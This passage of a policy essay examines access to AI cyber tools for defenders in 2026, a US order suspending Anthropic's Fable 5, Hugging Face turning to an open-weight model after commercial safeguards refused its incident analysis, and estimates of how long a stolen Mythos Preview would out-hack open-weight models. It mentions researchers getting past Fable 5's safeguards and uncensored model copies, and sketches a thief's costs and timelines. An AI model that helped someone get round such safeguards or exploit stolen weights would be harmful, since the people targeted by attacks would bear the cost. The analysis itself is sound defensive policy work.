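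The gap between the two tiers was already large in August, when OpenAI tested how often its models would help with advanced tasks such as combining several exploits. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% through Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% through Red. A hospital's security team rarely needs to do such tasks, so the test is a poor measure of Blue's usefulness to most defenders. Blue does reduce refusals on GPT-6 Sol, which found the most flaws in the Windows test.

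Other defenders can benefit without their own account. In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to run Claude Security's scans for companies on its Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model other instructions. Security firms can also apply to use Claude on a client's behalf, provided their staff review the results and the client never uses the model directly. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with its Daybreak partners. A small hospital could hire one of these firms instead of building its own team, but it would still have to pay the firm and act on the results.

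Permission is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it was in April, at least for organisations that own their code and can afford a subscription. Many of these organisations still lack people to run the scans and fix the flaws the model finds.

### Defenders who depend on another country's models

In July, ORF Middle East argued that programmes like Glasswing barely covered the Global South and that most developing countries had no way to join. It wrote that defenders would have to use publicly available tools to handle an attack on a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta. The 150 organisations that Anthropic added in June came from more than 15 countries, so most countries probably still had no partner.

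The October rules partly address this complaint. A hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta can apply for Defense Access if Anthropic sells its services there, and the published requirements don't include American nationality. But the US government helps review every application for Specialized Access, so a foreign organisation that wants the fullest access for testing a power grid needs that government's cooperation as well as Anthropic's.

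Even an approved foreign user can lose access suddenly. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, it received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

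The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in the Amazon report. This account comes from the company under restriction, but the security leaders who signed the June letter also thought other models could do the same.

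The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had confirmed the change. Some American organisations had regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including those abroad.

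Losing Fable 5 probably did less harm to defenders than losing Mythos 5, because Fable's safeguards already blocked much security work. Users also still had access to Anthropic's older models. But when Fable 5 came back, it had a new filter that flagged harmless coding requests more often.

A defender who switched to another American company might have faced similar restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also been under pressure to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A foreign defender who wants protection against such an order needs a model that no American company can switch off.

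### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

In July, commercial models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's analysis of its attack logs, so the company turned to the open-weight GLM 5.2, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). AI agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, which Hugging Face says would usually take days.

Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't name the models that refused. ORF Middle East names Fable 5, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable. According to ORF Middle East, Hugging Face had only Fable 5 because it fitted neither of Glasswing's categories, cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI later invited Hugging Face into its own programme.

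ORF Middle East concludes that nobody can list the next victims, and that most countries should build their defences on open models. Hugging Face more narrowly advises defenders to choose and test, before an attack, a model they can run themselves. It says it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

Running such a model is easier for Hugging Face than for a small clinic. GLM 5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. If each takes one byte, the weights need 744 gigabytes of memory, many times what an ordinary office computer has. Compression can reduce this. The clinic could also rent hardware, but it would then have to send its logs to another company's computers.

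Hugging Face could now apply for Defense Access, which covers incident response. But the attack spread through its systems over a weekend, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications in two days, so a victim who applied after discovering an attack might get approval too late. Approval also wouldn't keep the logs private, because Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain data so it can look for misuse.

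The incident shows that an open-weight model can be good enough for analysing logs. Finding flaws is a different task, and the incident isn't evidence that the same model could find as many as Mythos 5.

### Whether more people are finding flaws

Public records suggest that the ability to find flaws is spreading. The CVE entries for January to October 2026 credit about 2.6 times as many finders as those of a year earlier. According to Lbath and colleagues, the share of credits going to first-time finders fell every year from 2022 to 2025, reaching 51%, then jumped to 70% in 2026.

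Established finders also seem to be producing more. The number of entries that name a finder rose by a factor of 2.1. If credits rose equally fast, first-time finders received nearly three times as many as in 2025, and established finders received about 30% more.

Lbath and colleagues conclude that people without a track record can now find flaws more easily. That is a reasonable reading, but it doesn't mean that neglected software is getting more attention, because the newcomers could all be searching the same popular browser. A first-time finder may also be a new employee at a company that has searched for flaws for years.

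Other figures suggest the benefits are uneven. The entries that name an AI system as the finder come from only a few dozen organisations each quarter, although many people who use AI don't mention it. The faster growth in entries that software makers issue for their own products is also a bad sign for programs with no active maker, which have to rely on outsiders.

The CVE list can't show which programs nobody has searched for flaws, because a program with no entries may just be well written. Software written for one customer rarely appears in the list, since nobody else needs a public warning about it.

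When more people can find flaws, more people could also keep them secret and exploit them. If someone with no track record can find and report a flaw in a hospital's software, a criminal with the same tools can find it too.

### Who should get access first

*Asymmetry by Design*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed in 2025 that developers give defenders better access than attackers. Developers would promote wide access to low-risk tools, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous by default, while still giving defenders priority. Anthropic and OpenAI now use similar access tiers.

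Even if a developer gives a water utility an account, the utility may not have the staff to use it. CSIS therefore wants Congress to fund repairs in poorer sectors, and wants technology companies to share tools and experts with those sectors. It also proposes a security standard for software the federal government buys, to take effect six months after officials agree on the criteria. A hospital that bought the same software as a federal agency could also benefit.

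These proposals would take time, while CSIS wants organisations to strengthen their defences within months. The United States divides its critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, and no single agency is responsible for securing them all. Federal purchasing rules would not help secure abandoned programs or software that the government doesn't buy.

Even with more money, someone has to decide which software to scan first. Suppose one scan finds 70% of a program's flaws, and a second scan finds 70% of the rest. A second scan of a popular browser would find another 21% of its flaws, while a first scan of a neglected hospital program would find 70%. Suppose also that maintainers fix everything the scans find, and that the browser has 100 times as many users as the hospital program. The browser scan then protects more people from an attacker who picks programs at random, but the hospital scan does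 more to stop a thief who looks for software that nobody has checked.

Anthropic's preference for partners whose failure could affect 100 million people resembles the first choice. Adding smaller utilities and niche software makers would be closer to the second, but only if they can fix the flaws the scans find. When a device's manufacturer no longer exists, the owner may get more protection by spending the money on disconnecting or replacing the device.

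## How long a stolen model would stay ahead of what anyone can obtain

Neglected software may stay open to attack for years, but a stolen model gives the thief a special advantage against it only until other people can get an equally good model. The usual way to estimate this period is to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. For cyber tasks, published estimates range from four to fourteen months.

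### Five estimates of the delay

AISI matched each open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM 5.2 (June 2026) did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks, including one that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through. There GLM 5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated in July that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

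That range is for the best open-weight model available. On the same network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the strongest models for cyber tasks. AISI did little to tune the open-weight models for its tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, had given a similar figure of five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

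Lbath and colleagues report that Epoch AI published an estimate of 6 to 7 months in October. The estimate presumably uses the index Epoch AI described in June, which combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test the ability to write exploits.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, assessed GLM 5.3 in September and placed it about four months behind the best American models. This is the shortest of the five estimates, and it concerns a single model that was unusually strong for an open-weight one. CAISI tested the earlier GLM 5.2 with hacking puzzles and a benchmark that requires the model to build an exploit for a known flaw.

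In one of two estimates of their own, Lbath and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to the record scores of closed and open-weight models on twelve security benchmarks since 2024. The open-weight line runs about 8 months behind the closed one, with a range of 5.4 to 10.0 months. This result includes an earlier period when the delay was probably longer than it is now.

Lbath and colleagues base their other estimate on documented work on real software. In about June 2025, an AI agent for the first time found flaws without human help and was right most of the time. An agent running on an open-weight model did the same in April 2026, about 10 months later. The delay was about 14 months for results as accurate as an expert's. They call these figures upper bounds, because a model may have the ability for months before anyone uses it on real software and publishes the results.

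### GLM 5.3 against Mythos Preview

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the two models directly. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and has argued for restricting such models. But they concede that a free model had nearly caught up with one Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release.

The main test was ExploitBench, which The Decoder describes as a set of 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kumari reports that GLM 5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). A difference of six successes could easily be due to chance.

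Anthropic's second test used 100 tasks from an internal benchmark, in which the model had to take full control of what a program does next. GLM 5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. That is too few successes to tell which of the two is better, but both did better than Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which all scored zero.

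Both tests measure how well a model exploits flaws, and there is less evidence on how well models find new ones. Anthropic's researchers worked with GLM 5.3 to look for unknown flaws, and in one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer. The researchers also used it to find exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. Because people took part, these sessions don't show how many flaws the model would find alone, or how that number would compare with Mythos Preview's.

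### Why the tests disagree

In the Windows test, where models searched for unknown flaws without hints, open-weight models were much further behind. Kim and colleagues found that the three open-weight models reported 13 to 19 flaws each, while the closed flagship models reported 25 to 116. GLM 5.3 reported the fewest of the six models, with 13.

This is partly because writing an exploit for a known flaw and finding an unknown one are different skills. GLM 5.3 looked at 113 of the 154 functions in which any model found a flaw, but reported flaws in only 13 of them. It also ran almost as many experiments as GPT-6 Sol (about 12,600 against 13,300), but crashed Windows 76 times, compared with Sol's 431. So GLM 5.3 looked in many of the right places but recognised few of the flaws. ExploitBench removes that difficulty by telling the model which flaw to exploit.

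Uren cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5 from January that showed the same pattern. It found the model competitive with two-month-old closed models on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

The studies also express the gap in different units. A few months' delay can mean a large difference in results if the best models are improving quickly. If the number of flaws closed models find doubles every three months, an open-weight model six months behind will find only a quarter as many. The Windows test also left out Mythos Preview and included only newer closed models, so it can't show whether GLM 5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview.

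How long a stolen model would stay ahead also depends on the type of software being searched for flaws. Windows comes without source code, which makes its flaws harder to find. When Galea Curmi and Wilde gave models the source code of a TypeScript program, GLM 5.3 found more flaws than any other model they tested.

Easy benchmarks can hide a gap between models. GLM 5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Kim and colleagues note that Anthropic no longer reports CyberGym results because the best models have nearly saturated it. Z.ai also trained GLM 5.3 on security tasks, which may have helped it more on benchmarks than on unfamiliar software.

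A model that finds fewer flaws isn't always less dangerous. In the Windows test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 19 flaws and the closed Grok 4.7 found 25, but the researchers estimated that DeepSeek's would earn more in bug bounties ($68,000 against $57,500). DeepSeek's search cost $208, compared with $4,120 for Grok's. A thief with a limited budget might prefer DeepSeek to a stolen copy of Grok. Spending more on DeepSeek wouldn't necessarily let it match Sol, though, because it had almost stopped finding new flaws by the end of its search.

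### If someone had stolen Mythos Preview in April

A thief who had copied the weights of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, would have had a model that could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine these into a complete attack. That combination worried Anthropic most, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps.

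Anthropic's partners had the same model for defence, but no attacker could have downloaded anything comparable. The table shows when, under each estimate of the delay, attackers could have downloaded a model comparable to Mythos Preview.

| Estimate | Delay in months | End of the exclusive period |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About 4 | Early August 2026 |
| AISI | 4 to 7 | Early August to early November 2026 |
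| Epoch AI | 6 to 7 | Early October to early November 2026 |
| Lbath and colleagues, benchmarks | About 8 (5.4 to 10.0) | Early December 2026 (mid-September to early February 2027) |
| Lbath and colleagues, documented use | 10 to 14 | Early February to early June 2027 |

How long the thief's lead would have lasted depends on the skill. Tests by the security company Semgrep and reporting by *The Wall Street Journal* put GLM 5.2 in roughly the same range as Mythos at targeted flaw detection, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Z.ai released that model on 13 June, less than ten weeks after the imagined theft. The lead in building exploits would have lasted longer. Z.ai announced GLM 5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. That would make the lead in this skill a little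 under five months.

The lead may have lasted even longer for finding flaws in code that experts had already searched for years. Lbath and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could do this as accurately as an expert by May. As of 7 November, seven months after the imagined theft, they had no direct evidence that any open-weight model or publicly available service had matched it. One may have done so without anyone publishing the figures that would show it.

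The stolen copy would still have some value even if the scores were equal. Different models find different flaws, as the Windows test showed, so a thief with both GLM 5.3 and Mythos Preview would probably find more flaws than someone with GLM 5.3 alone.

A rival closed model could have shortened the stolen model's lead. GPT-5.5 also appeared in April, and it was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. An attacker who could open an account and get past its safeguards might have had a similar ability within weeks, though without the privacy and permanence of a stolen copy.

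### Whether fixes would have arrived in time

The median fix takes 96 to 119 days under the Zero Day Initiative's disclosure process. If defenders had reported a flaw on the day of the theft, a typical fix would have come out between 12 July and 4 August, about three to seven weeks before GLM 5.3's weights were due. It takes another 27 to 41 days for half of the vulnerable machines to get a fix, so roughly half would still have been exposed when the thief was no longer the only one able to build such exploits.

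But defenders needed time to find the flaws. They had to report a flaw by some point in May for a typical fix to come out by 28 August, when the weights were due. More than two thirds of the reports Anthropic had sent to open-source maintainers by November went out after 22 May, which was too late. Many of those maintainers also took longer to fix flaws than the companies in the Zero Day Initiative's records, or never fixed them.

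If the exclusive period had lasted seven months, flaws reported as late as July would typically have had a fix before the period ended. The extra time, about ten weeks, would have helped defenders most if nobody had stolen the model. After a theft, the thief would also have had those weeks without competition from people using open-weight models.

The thief could also keep some benefits after the stolen model lost its lead. Someone who used Mythos Preview to enter a company's network in May could still be there in September, when other attackers had GLM 5.3. Any flaws the thief had found and kept secret would stay usable until someone else found and fixed them.

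### The hardware a thief needs

Anyone can download GLM 5.3, but many attackers would have to rent machines or use a hosting company to run it. eWeek gives the model's size as about 700 billion parameters, and Tom's Hardware says a copy with its refusals removed would take an enormous amount of computing power to run at a workable speed.

Hosted open-weight models are cheap to use. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens costs $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A thief who wants to run Mythos Preview in secret can't use a commercial service and has to set up the hardware and software before the first search for flaws. Anthropic charged its partners $125 per million output tokens, which suggests the model is expensive to run, although the price may include a large profit.

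A search on slow hardware could take up much of the exclusive period. Suppose the thief wants to search 1,000 programs and lets the model write 3 million tokens about each, the budget for one component in the Windows test. If the machines produce 1,000 tokens a second, the search takes about 35 days. At 100 tokens a second it takes almost a year, and open-weight models would probably catch up before it finished. Searching only ten programs would take less than four days even at the slower speed.

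### A copy that grows old and a leap that nobody matches

A copy of Mythos Preview stolen in April would have fallen behind Anthropic's own version by May. That month, AISI tested a newer version that outperformed both the original and GPT-5.5, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

The newer version doesn't end the thief's exclusive period, since other attackers couldn't get it either. The thief could try to steal it too, but would have to get past Anthropic's security again.

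The estimates are least reliable when ability leaps suddenly, as AISI warned when it published its own. Kimi K3 seemed to justify the warning. In a joint test by CAISI and AISI, it beat GLM 5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at writing exploits, according to The Decoder. CAISI says the testers turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the gap reflects what those models can do without safeguards.

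GLM 5.3 then matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench within weeks. But the other leading open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, still scored zero on Anthropic's internal test when the company published its results on 29 September, almost six months after the imagined theft. The thief's exclusive period for writing exploits therefore ended only because Z.ai chose to publish GLM 5.3's weights. Z.ai had at first limited the model to selected security partners, and if it had kept the weights private, the thief could have stayed ahead of every downloadable model for at least another month.

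Restricting access to a model might also slow imitation. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training on another model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 lagged at writing exploits. A developer that relies on distillation will have trouble copying an ability that few customers can use. But Z.ai attributes GLM 5.3's gains to artificial training environments and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A developer that can train a model this way doesn't need access to the restricted one. Depending on which method rivals use, a future lead could therefore last much longer than five months or hardly at all.
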